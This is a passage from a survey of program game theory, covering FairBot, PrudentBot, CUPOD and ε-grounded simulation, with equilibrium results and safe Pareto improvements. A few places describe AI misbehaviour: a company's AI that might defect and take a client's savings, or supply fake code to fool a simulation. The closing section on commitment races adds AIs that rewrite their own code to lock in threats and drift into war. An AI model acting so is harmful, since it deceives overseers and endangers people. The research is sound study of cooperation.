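3. It follows that if *S* is provable, both FairBots cooperate. But this is just what *S* asserts, so the reasoning so far amounts to a proof of *S*.
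4. Since *S* is provable, both FairBots cooperate.

The same reasoning doesn't lead the FairBots to defect, even though mutual defection looks equally consistent at first. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. A proof of mutual cooperation therefore makes both programs cooperate, while a proof of defection would have no effect on what they do.

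The argument also works when the two programs have different text, so FairBot avoids CliqueBot's main weakness. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can do so even when they search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that the systems have enough logic in common.

FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will cooperate, and if its axioms are sound, the opponent does. A program playing against FairBot therefore can't get 3, and the most it can get is 2, from mutual cooperation. Another FairBot gets 2, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

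### PrudentBot

Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues design PrudentBot to gain the extra 1. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, the program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and it is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

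The additional test needs a stronger set of axioms. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. No such proof exists if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, but Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would not cooperate with copies of itself.

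Barasz and colleagues study a class of programs whose actions depend only on whether certain statements about their opponents' behaviour are provable. They show that a program in this class can cooperate mutually with FairBot while defecting against unconditional cooperators only if it considers how its opponent treats third parties, as PrudentBot does.

### Proof searches of limited length

A real program can't search forever, so Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters. (Counting lines wouldn't work, because a three-line proof could have a line too long for any computer to store.) If *k* is very small, FairBot finds no proofs and defects even against an unconditional cooperator. Even with a larger limit, Löb's original theorem doesn't determine what two FairBots do, because a proof may exist but be too long for them to find.

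Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches. Let *P*(*k*) be a statement about programs with search limit *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the proof system can prove, for every *k*, that if *P*(*k*) has a proof within the limit then *P*(*k*) is true. Then it can prove *P*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. FairBots with a large enough limit therefore cooperate with each other.

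The result extends to a broad class of programs, which Critch calls *G*-fair. A program is *G*-fair if it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation can be proved within a length limit that grows with the length of the opponent's source code. Any two such programs cooperate with each other if both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. A revised version of this work appeared in a logic journal in 2019.

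*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* assumes for simplicity that these programs search for a proof by going through all possible strings in alphabetical order, which would be extremely slow because it takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the order doesn't affect the theorem, and if the search began with the right proof, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. So a developer could make cooperation much faster by publishing a suitable proof together with the program.

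### The program that gives the benefit of the doubt

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* calls the limited FairBot "DUPOC" (defect unless proof of cooperation) and compares it with its mirror image, "CUPOD" (cooperate unless proof of defection). CUPOD seems nicer because it defects only when it has a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator.

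Yet two CUPODs with large search limits defect against each other. Finding a proof that both defect would make both defect, so Löb's theorem applies just as it does to FairBot. If their search limits were too small for them to prove anything, they would cooperate.

In this case, better inspection destroys cooperation. The paper warns that if two companies or other institutions cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, greater transparency may lead them to defect. It suggests that an institution that expects to become more transparent should first adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other side will.

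The paper conjectured that when FairBot plays CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, and explained why an apparently easy proof fails. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD, which suggests that the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot would have to be the one that defects. But the swap also changes the statements that the programs try to prove. Unless the proof system treats the two actions alike, a statement with a short proof might become one with only a long proof, or none.

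### Machine-checked results

Duclaux and colleagues make the easy argument valid by choosing a suitable proof system. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Every symbol counts equally towards a proof's length. Swapping the two actions throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length, so a search succeeds if and only if the same search with the actions swapped does. This means that FairBot and CUPOD take opposite actions when they have the same search limit. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

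Whatever the limit on its proof search, FairBot defects against CUPOD and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1. FairBot would cooperate if it found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, but no such proof exists within its limit. The result is specific to proof systems with this symmetry, so the conjecture could still fail in others.

Duclaux and colleagues also formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote over roughly two months. Readers who trust Lean and an existing logic library need to check only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs with limited resources, which earlier work had assumed. The proven bound is weaker than the assumed one, but it is enough for the limited version of Löb's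 theorem.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They prove that DIMCID defects against every program once its search limit is large enough. The original example had DIMCID cooperating with an unconditional cooperator, which seems plausible because cooperating would not make that opponent defect.

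This is because an "if … then" statement in formal logic is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose DIMCID has a proof that it will defect. Then "I cooperate" is false, which makes "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" true whatever the opponent does, so DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID will defect therefore makes it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Translucent players consider how the opponent would actually respond to a different choice, which the logical "if" captures poorly.

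A similar program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" doesn't have this problem. A proof that it would defect would also prove that statement, because the "if" part would be false, and the program would then cooperate. So no such proof exists in a sound system. The program cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot.

### When a search fails

Some match-ups remain open because one program would have to prove that another program's search fails. A program with limit *k* cannot always prove this about another search with the same limit, even though the search is finite and its failure is a definite fact. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't.

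If AntiBot found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. In a sound system, it therefore finds no such proof and defects. That AntiBot defects follows from the failure of its search. But if a proof of that failure, together with the conclusion that AntiBot defects, fit within the length limit, AntiBot would have found it. Proving that a search has failed can require a longer proof than any the search considered.

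How much longer is unknown, and for the open match-ups Duclaux and colleagues trace the question to an unsolved problem in logic. Peano Arithmetic can prove, for any particular *n*, that no proof of up to *n* characters leads to a contradiction, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about *n* characters. The answer could decide whether FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. That program always cooperates with FairBot, but only because its search for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD fails, and FairBot would have to prove within its own limit that the search fails.

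The same problem affects PrudentBot. To cooperate with FairBot, a version with a limited search has to prove that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. The original PrudentBot used PA+1 for this, but the limited version runs both of its tests in the same system with the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that two limited PrudentBots cooperate if proofs of failure are short enough, and otherwise defect. The table gives their results for large search limits, with C for cooperate, D for defect, and the row program's action first. Two entries in one cell mean the outcome depends on the open problem.

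| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | CUPOD | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C or D, D |
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | C, D or D, D |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C or D, D | D, C or D, D | C, C or D, D |

### Would anyone choose these programs?

These theorems show that cooperative programs are best responses to each other, but not that Alice and Bob will submit them. In a small enough game, the choice can be easy. Kalai and colleagues imagine a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers. Each spouse can also go without a lawyer and be either cooperative or aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, and is sometimes better.

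That advantage disappears once any program is allowed. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with everyone except FairBot. Against it, a program that always defects gets 3 and FairBot gets 0. For almost any program, one can construct an opponent that singles it out this way, so Alice's best choice depends on what she expects Bob to submit.

Suppose she thinks Bob will submit FairBot with probability *r*, an unconditional cooperator with probability *s*, and otherwise a program that always defects. Her expected payoff is then 2*r* + 2*s* if she submits FairBot and 3*s* if she always defects, so she should prefer FairBot only if 2*r* is greater than *s*. If *r* is 10% and *s* is 30%, for example, she earns 0.8 with FairBot and 0.9 by defecting. CliqueBot would also earn her 0.9, and would earn more only if Bob might submit exactly the same text.

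Choosing well also requires Alice to predict how programs will behave against each other, which is hard even with their full source code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* reports a survey that asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two FairBots would do against each other. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% answered that the FairBots would defect. The paper argues that assuming designers are in equilibrium makes little sense if they can't foresee the outcome of a single game.

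Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve short programs, including each program with itself, and could not determine the outcome of nine. For any given search limit, the programs' texts fully determine the outcome, and running them would in principle reveal it, but the searches are far too long for anyone to complete. This weakens the first premise of the argument that inspection leads to equilibrium, which is that inspection tells each agent what the other's policy does.

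## Agents that simulate each other

Running a program is often much easier than proving what it will do. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A follow-up tournament instead gave programs a safe way to run their opponents.

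The obvious program for Alice to submit runs Bob's program against her own and copies Bob's action. But if Bob submits the same kind of program, the two simulate each other forever and neither acts.

### Cooperating at random to stop the regress

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot fixes this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε, without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and copies the result.

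Suppose that Alice and Bob both submit it with ε = 0.1. Each time either program runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates at once if the number is below 0.1. A run might go as follows:

1. Alice's program draws 0.52, so it runs a copy of Bob's.
2. The copy of Bob's program draws 0.31, so it runs a copy of Alice's.
3. The copy of Alice's program draws 0.07, so it cooperates.
4. The copy of Bob's program copies this action, and Alice's program copies it in turn.

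Bob's real program separately makes its own run, probably of a different length. Both runs end in cooperation, because cooperating is the only action a program ever chooses without copying.

Each call has a 10% chance of ending the chain, so Alice's program makes 1/ε = 10 calls on average, counting the first. Fewer than 1% of chains exceed 44 calls. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host Daniel Filan objects to Oesterheld that most of these calls achieve nothing. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that software that detected the pattern could pick the chain's length at random and skip the calls.

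To see whether Alice could do better with another program, suppose hers cooperates with Bob's with probability *x*. Bob's program runs hers on the same input that it receives in the real game, so the simulation also cooperates with probability *x*. Bob's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. This is 1 if Alice's program always cooperates and ε if it always defects, a difference of 1 − ε. By the one-third rule, she does best to cooperate when

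1 − ε ≥ 1/3,

or equivalently when ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same bound for a Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 added to every payoff, and shows that the program also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. With ε = 0.1, a program that always defects would earn Alice 0.3 instead of 2. The players can use different values of ε, and one of them can even use 0 as long as the other does not.

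The extra line makes the program slightly exploitable. Against an opponent that always defects, it loses ε on average, whereas the proof-based FairBot loses nothing. Halving ε halves this loss but doubles the average number of calls in a chain.

### Opponents that always cooperate

Like the proof-based FairBot, the ε-grounded version gives up the extra payoff of 1 it could get by defecting against programs that cooperate unconditionally. To exploit them, it would have to determine whether the opponent would still cooperate if it defected. Filan points out on AXRP that it isn't clear what simulation would answer this, because running the opponent against a different program that defects is not the same test.

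Oesterheld replies that exploiting an unconditional cooperator could be a mistake. Suppose Bob chooses his program at random from a list. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. If Alice's program defects against the first, she gains 1 when Bob chose that program but loses 3 when he chose the second. So she does best to cooperate with every program on the list if each is more than a third as likely as the one before it.

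Whether this is a good reason to cooperate depends on who wrote the opponent's program. Oesterheld would expect such a scheme only from someone who knew the theory, and guesses that perhaps 30% of the programs in a real tournament don't work. Defecting is the better choice against those programs.

### A repeated game inside a single meeting

Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit-for-tat. Its immediate cooperation corresponds to tit-for-tat's cooperation in the first round, and the simulated action corresponds to the other player's last move. The same method turns any repeated-game policy that reacts only to the last move into a program for a one-shot game. It can't reproduce grim trigger, which depends on every earlier round.

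*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* makes the comparison exact by replacing the two separate simulations with one that both agents watch. A device runs copies of both agents playing the game and shows the result to the real agents before they act. If there were only one simulation, agents who had watched it would know that they were real. Their actions could no longer influence each other, so they would defect. The device therefore lets the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, but at each level there is some chance, say 1%, that it runs no further simulation. An agent that has watched seven nested simulations cannot tell whether it is real or part of an eighth.

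Only the real agents' actions earn payoffs. If the device simulates with probability γ at each level, the probability that exactly *k* simulations lie beneath the real game is (1 − γ)γ*ᵏ*. A repeated game in which each round counts for γ times the one before gives the same relative weight to round *k* + 1. Any pair of policies therefore yields the same payoffs in both games, after rescaling, so the two games have the same equilibria.

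Under grim trigger, both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a simulation. Whatever an agent has watched, it is real with probability 1 − γ. If it is real, defecting gains 1. If it is simulated, the real agents will later see the defection and both defect, which lowers the payoff by 2. Cooperating is at least as good when 2γ ≥ 1 − γ, or γ ≥ 1/3, the same threshold as in the repeated game. A 1% chance of refusal gives γ = 0.99, which meets this condition.

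The device also has the drawbacks of repeated games. If γ is close enough to 1, the agents can sustain any payoffs above their minimax payoffs, including unfair ones. For example, one agent might have to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation also unravels if the agents know that the device never runs more than a certain number of simulations. An agent that has watched that many will know it is real and defect, so cooperation fails as it does when players know which round is the last.

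All of this requires that agents cannot tell simulation from reality. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes a case where this is easy to arrange. Alice and Bob each authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and each gives her a program that reads a list of simulated donations and outputs a number. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her own computer, so unless the software has a flaw, the programs cannot tell which run determines the real donations. If the agents had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, she would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems to simulate them.

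### Three or more players

With three players, each ε-grounded FairBot would have to simulate two opponents. It makes two new calls with probability 1 − ε and none otherwise, an average of 2 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the expected number of simulations grows by a factor of 1.8 at each level and reaches about 357 at the tenth.

Cooper and colleagues show that such a process may never end. It finishes only if the first program acts at once or both of its simulations finish, so the probability *f* of finishing satisfies

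*f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). For ε below ½, the probability of finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1.

Simulating one other player, chosen at random, is sometimes enough. Cooper and colleagues show that this sustains cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can punish a defector by defecting against everyone. It fails when the punishment has to target the right player. In one of their examples (names added), Alice and Bob can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or take 8 for themselves. Carol can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If Carol's program simulates only Bob's and finds that it takes the 8, Bob may be the original defector or may be responding to a defection by Alice.

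Their solution makes all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a list of random numbers as part of its input, and the position of the first number below ε determines which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the program is in round four. To reconstruct the earlier rounds, it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened lists. The list starting at 0.35 gives round three, the one starting at 0.81 gives round two, and the one starting at 0.04 gives round one, in which programs act without simulating anyone.

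Since no simulation goes back past round one, the process always finishes. The same simulations recur many times, so the programs need to store their results. Otherwise, the expected running time is infinite when ε is small.

Programs of this kind can respond to the whole imaginary history, as grim trigger does. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the case where all the players' programs receive the same random list. If the players could reach a combination of payoffs, with coordinated randomisation if necessary, and it gives each of them more than their minimax payoff, then some equilibrium of these programs achieves it when ε is small enough. In the proof, the programs punish any player whose program uses private random numbers. On AXRP, Oesterheld acknowledges that the programs match a repeated game only if everyone uses the same random list and the same ε, although programs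 with different values of ε still finish.

### Without shared randomness

If each program has its own list of random numbers, a simulation shows only what the opponent might do with different random numbers, not what it is about to do. A player can exploit this by deviating at random.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates, here called Alice, Bob and Carol, who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only Alice defects, she gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

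Suppose Alice's program defects with probability ¾. The programs of Bob and Carol each simulate hers with their own random numbers, so each detects a defection with probability at most ¾. Whether one detects it is independent of whether the other does, and of whether Alice's program really defects. Both hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16, and then Alice gets 9. Otherwise she gets 14 three-quarters of the time and 10 the rest, which averages 13. Overall she expects at least

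9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. If Bob and Carol instead punished her by defecting, she would still expect about 10.66. With a shared random list, they could hire their lawyers at the same time and hold her to 9.

The problem disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, because it then makes no difference whether the punishments coincide. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness, though it doesn't cover payoffs that require coordinated randomisation. In the game where Carol can move money, Alice gains 5 by defecting. If the others detect it, she loses 3 from Bob's defection and 3 from Carol's penalty. Detection is nearly as likely as defection, so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is below 1/6.

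A program can sometimes deter cheating by simulating the other player's program more than once. Suppose Alice can keep $3 or send it to Bob, which doubles it to $6. Bob can then return $4 and keep $2, or keep everything. If Alice's program runs Bob's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time earns Bob ¾ × $3 = $2.25 on average. An honest program, which always returns $4, earns him only $2. If Alice's program instead runs Bob's twice and requires both runs to return $4, cheating a quarter of the time earns him only about $1.69, and no other rate of cheating earns him more than $2. Alice's program can repeat the test because Bob's does not simulate hers.

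Even so, simulation-based programs cannot make full cooperation an equilibrium for the pirates without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove this by assigning each run of a program a depth, the number of levels of simulation it involves. If a deviation occurs only at depth *t* or more, a program can detect it only when its own depth is greater than *t*.

Let *t* be the largest number for which Alice's program reaches depth *t* with probability at least ¾, and suppose it defects whenever it reaches that depth. To make this unprofitable, Bob's program must reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least ¾. But Bob's program could then defect at depth *t* + 1, and making that unprofitable would require Alice's program to reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least ¾, which contradicts the choice of *t*.

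The result excludes programs that punish by never halting. Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can sustain full cooperation in this game, so avoiding their fragility means giving up some cooperation. No one has yet determined exactly which equilibria simulation-based programs can reach without shared randomness.

### A test that avoids nested simulations

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to avoid nested simulations. It calls an agent "nice" if the agent does not exploit opponents it believes will cooperate, and proposes cooperating only with nice agents. The first version of the test for niceness runs the opponent once, against a program that always cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot passes this test after two calls.

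The test fails because an opponent can recognise it. A program that always cooperates ignores its input, so it still cooperates when run with no opponent, but the testing program crashes. An opponent can use this difference to cooperate during the test and defect in the real game.

A second version edits a copy of the opponent's code instead. It substitutes the answer "cooperate" wherever the opponent simulates the tester, then checks whether the edited program can still defect. But two testers of this kind defect against each other because neither simulates the other, which means the edit changes nothing.

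The second version also approves a program that simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if the simulation hasn't returned an answer by then. The edited copy answers instantly and passes, but in the real game the simulation may take too long, so the program defects. The ε-grounded FairBot has the same weakness, since a long chain of calls can exceed its opponent's time limit.

### Paying to simulate one player

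There is no regress if only one player can simulate the other. Kovařík and colleagues study this case and assume simulation has a cost. In their main example, Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate a company's AI before deciding whether to let it manage her savings. If she walks away, both sides get nothing. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, the company would probably cheat her, so she walks away.

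Simulation makes trust possible, but Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium. If she did, the company would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. But if she always did that, the company would always defect. Each side therefore has to randomise so that the other is indifferent.

- **The company defects with probability 7%.** Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected, and 7% of $100,000 is exactly what simulating costs.
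- **Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6.** Defecting earns the company $150,000 only if she trusts blindly, which averages $25,000, the same as cooperating.

Alice gains 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 on average, and the company gains $25,000. Walking away is still an equilibrium, because she has no reason to pay for a simulation if she expects the company to defect almost every time.

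A lower price for simulating makes the company defect less often. It doesn't change how often Alice simulates, which depends only on the company's payoffs. If simulating cost $1,000, the company would defect 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750. If it cost more than $20,000, she would do better to walk away.

These calculations assume that simulation reveals the AI's actual choice even if the AI randomises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) relaxes this assumption. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that the company could supply fake code or change the code after sharing it.

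### When simulation helps and when it harms

Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting one player simulate the other can benefit both when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. Suppose that if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action first, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Then, leaving aside certain ties between payoffs, adding simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both than any they had before, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

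In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. But in some other games it hurts the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. The following payoffs, with Alice's listed first, give an example.

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better by going left whatever Alice does, so without simulation he goes left, and she goes down and gets 2. If she can simulate him for free, there is a second equilibrium in which he goes right. She sees this in the simulation, and her best response is to go up, which gives her 1 and him 2. He wouldn't gain by going left, because she would see that too and go down, leaving him with 1.

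Simulation can also harm both players by destroying privacy. Suppose Alice proposes a business that would earn her and Bob 100 each, and Bob would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Guessing the password isn't worth the risk of jail, so without simulation they go into business together. If Alice could easily simulate Bob's choice of password, she would steal his money. Bob would foresee this and turn her down, so neither would earn the 100.

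In other games, both players benefit only if each simulation deducts a moderate amount from the simulator's payoff. This can happen when either player can refuse to take part, and the deal is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates but unfair to the other player if the simulator always does.

No simple test separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones. Kovařík and colleagues consider whether simulation at a given cost adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. They prove that this question is co-NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for answering it would show that P equals NP, which remains an open question. The task is much easier when the game's payoffs contain no ties or other coincidences and the cost of simulation is low enough. One can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff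 table.

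## Which equilibrium is reached when there are many

The folk theorems show that letting agents read or run each other's programs can add many equilibria. So even if Alice's and Bob's agents are certain to reach an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they might get 2 each, 0 each, or unequal payoffs such as 0.5 and 2.5.

### Leaving mutual defection

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because no program can earn more than 0 against one that always defects. But either player could switch to FairBot without losing anything, since FairBot also gets 0 against such a program, and each would get 2 if both switched. If both have submitted FairBot, a player who switches to always defecting gets 0 instead of 2. If Alice is sure that Bob will submit one of these two programs but doesn't know which, she should submit FairBot.

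### FairBots of different designs

Designers who work separately may build different kinds of FairBot. Oesterheld proves that the proof-based and ε-grounded versions cooperate with each other:

1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, the proof-based program finds it and cooperates.
2. If the proof-based program cooperates, so does the ε-grounded one, because it either cooperates at once or copies its opponent.
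3. Therefore, if one can prove that the ε-grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and both programs cooperate.

The result extends to the program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and to a modified PrudentBot. The original PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The modified version requires only proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ ≤ 1 − ε. Any two of these four programs form a cooperative equilibrium if ε ≤ 2/3. CliqueBot is incompatible with all of them because it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own.

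### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria of a program game in which each player chooses from eight programs. These are FairBot, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, and four programs that decide mainly by simulating how the opponent treats the unconditional cooperator and defector. The game has 21 extreme equilibria, and mixing these gives all the others. The extreme equilibria fall into three groups.

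| | Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | 1 | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| **Full defection** | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBot with probability at least 1/9. In one such equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with probability 1/3 and the unconditional cooperator otherwise. A player who always defected against this mixture would get 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average, the same as from cooperating, so defecting would be better if FairBot were any less likely in the mixture.

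Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to find out which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and those that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations ended in full cooperation. FairBot survived in every one, usually alongside other cooperative programs.

Mutual defection doesn't last in this model because FairBot loses nothing to defectors and gains when it meets itself. If a share *f* of the population is FairBot and the rest always defect, FairBot earns 2*f* on average and the defectors earn 0. FairBot therefore spreads, though very slowly at first if it is rare.

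When Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, one that cooperates with everyone except FairBot and one that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. Defectors earn 3 against the first troll and FairBot earns 0, so in a population of defectors with a share *t* of these trolls and a share *f* of FairBots, defectors do better than FairBot as long as 3*t* is greater than 2*f*. By the time the trolls have died out, FairBot may be so rare that it takes an extremely long time to recover. Adding two more programs brought the figure back to 100%, because one of them acts much like FairBot but the first troll cooperates with it.

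The outcomes of two of FairBot's match-ups in the main set of eight are also uncertain, because they depend on the open problem about proof lengths. The main analysis assumes that FairBot defects in both match-ups while its opponent cooperates. If both programs cooperate instead, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation, and the rest are still defecting when the simulation ends.

Removing CUPOD made no difference, but all the sets that Duclaux and colleagues tested include FairBot, so their results don't show whether cooperation would emerge if nobody had thought of FairBot. Replicator dynamics also requires many meetings, over which successful programs spread. If Alice and Bob each choose one program for a single meeting, they can rely only on their expectations of each other.

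### When players want different equilibria

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBots of every design aim for the same outcome, but in Chicken, each driver would rather be the one who goes straight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that the players may be unable to reach an agreement even if they can make binding ones. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but if each is confident that the other will swerve anyway, neither will want to toss it. Each also has a reason to feign this confidence.

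*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how equilibrium selection can go wrong even when programs read each other perfectly. In a version of the paper's example, Alice and Bob each have an AI assistant that names one of three times for a meeting. If the assistants name different times, there is no meeting and both get 0. If they agree, slot 1 gives Alice 3 and Bob 1, slot 2 gives Alice 1 and Bob 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1.

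Each player considers two programs. The firm program always names its owner's favourite slot. The flexible program accepts its opponent's slot if it reads that the opponent is firm, and otherwise names its owner's favourite.

| | Bob's program is firm | Bob's program is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's program is firm** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Alice's program is flexible** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two flexible programs also fail to meet, because each reads that the other isn't firm and so picks its own slot. In each of the two equilibria, one program is firm and the other flexible, and the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. Alice and Bob therefore face much the same problem in choosing programs as they did in bargaining over slots.

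If Alice thinks that Bob will submit the flexible program with probability *r* and the firm one otherwise, submitting the firm program earns her 3*r* on average. A program that always names slot 2 earns her 1, so she should be firm if *r* is above 1/3. If Bob reasons the same way, both submit firm programs and get 0, the worst payoff in the game. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, since each player has chosen the best program given their own beliefs. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either player would have done better by giving way.

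The fourth premise of the argument that inspection leads to equilibrium is that each agent responds optimally to what it learns. The argument fails here because the firm programs don't respond at all to what they read.

### Committing before reading the other policy

A player can benefit from submitting an agent that ignores its opponent. If Bob's agent in Chicken reads Alice's and then plays a best response, Alice should send an agent that always goes straight. Bob's agent will swerve, so she gets 3 and he gets 1. Bob would have done better with an agent that committed to going straight before reading hers, if hers read about the commitment in time.

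Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences may race to commit themselves. What each agent knows when it commits matters more than the exact time it commits, because an agent that has already learned of the other's commitment has a reason to give in to it.

If both agents commit without knowing what the other has done, they crash. Suppose that agents who both wait would agree to swerve and get 2 each. Choosing whether to commit or wait then has the same payoffs as Chicken, and Alice's agent should commit if it thinks Bob's is more likely than not to wait. Verifying commitments doesn't help if it happens only after both agents have committed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can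 see that the other has done the same.

Even agents that want only a fair deal can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who tries to bully them. One thinks demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives is bullying, while the other judges by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains. When they meet years later, each may see the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

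One objection is that a capable AI would foresee the danger of commitment races. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early leads agents to decide before they have thought enough. Another objection is that ruinous threats are rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself far more easily than a person can, by altering its own code, and could make the commitment more credible. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

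### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for "safe" changes to a game, which improve on the original outcome whatever it would have been. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over some territory. The parties could tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This avoids the harm of fighting, and the parties don't have to agree on who deserves the territory.

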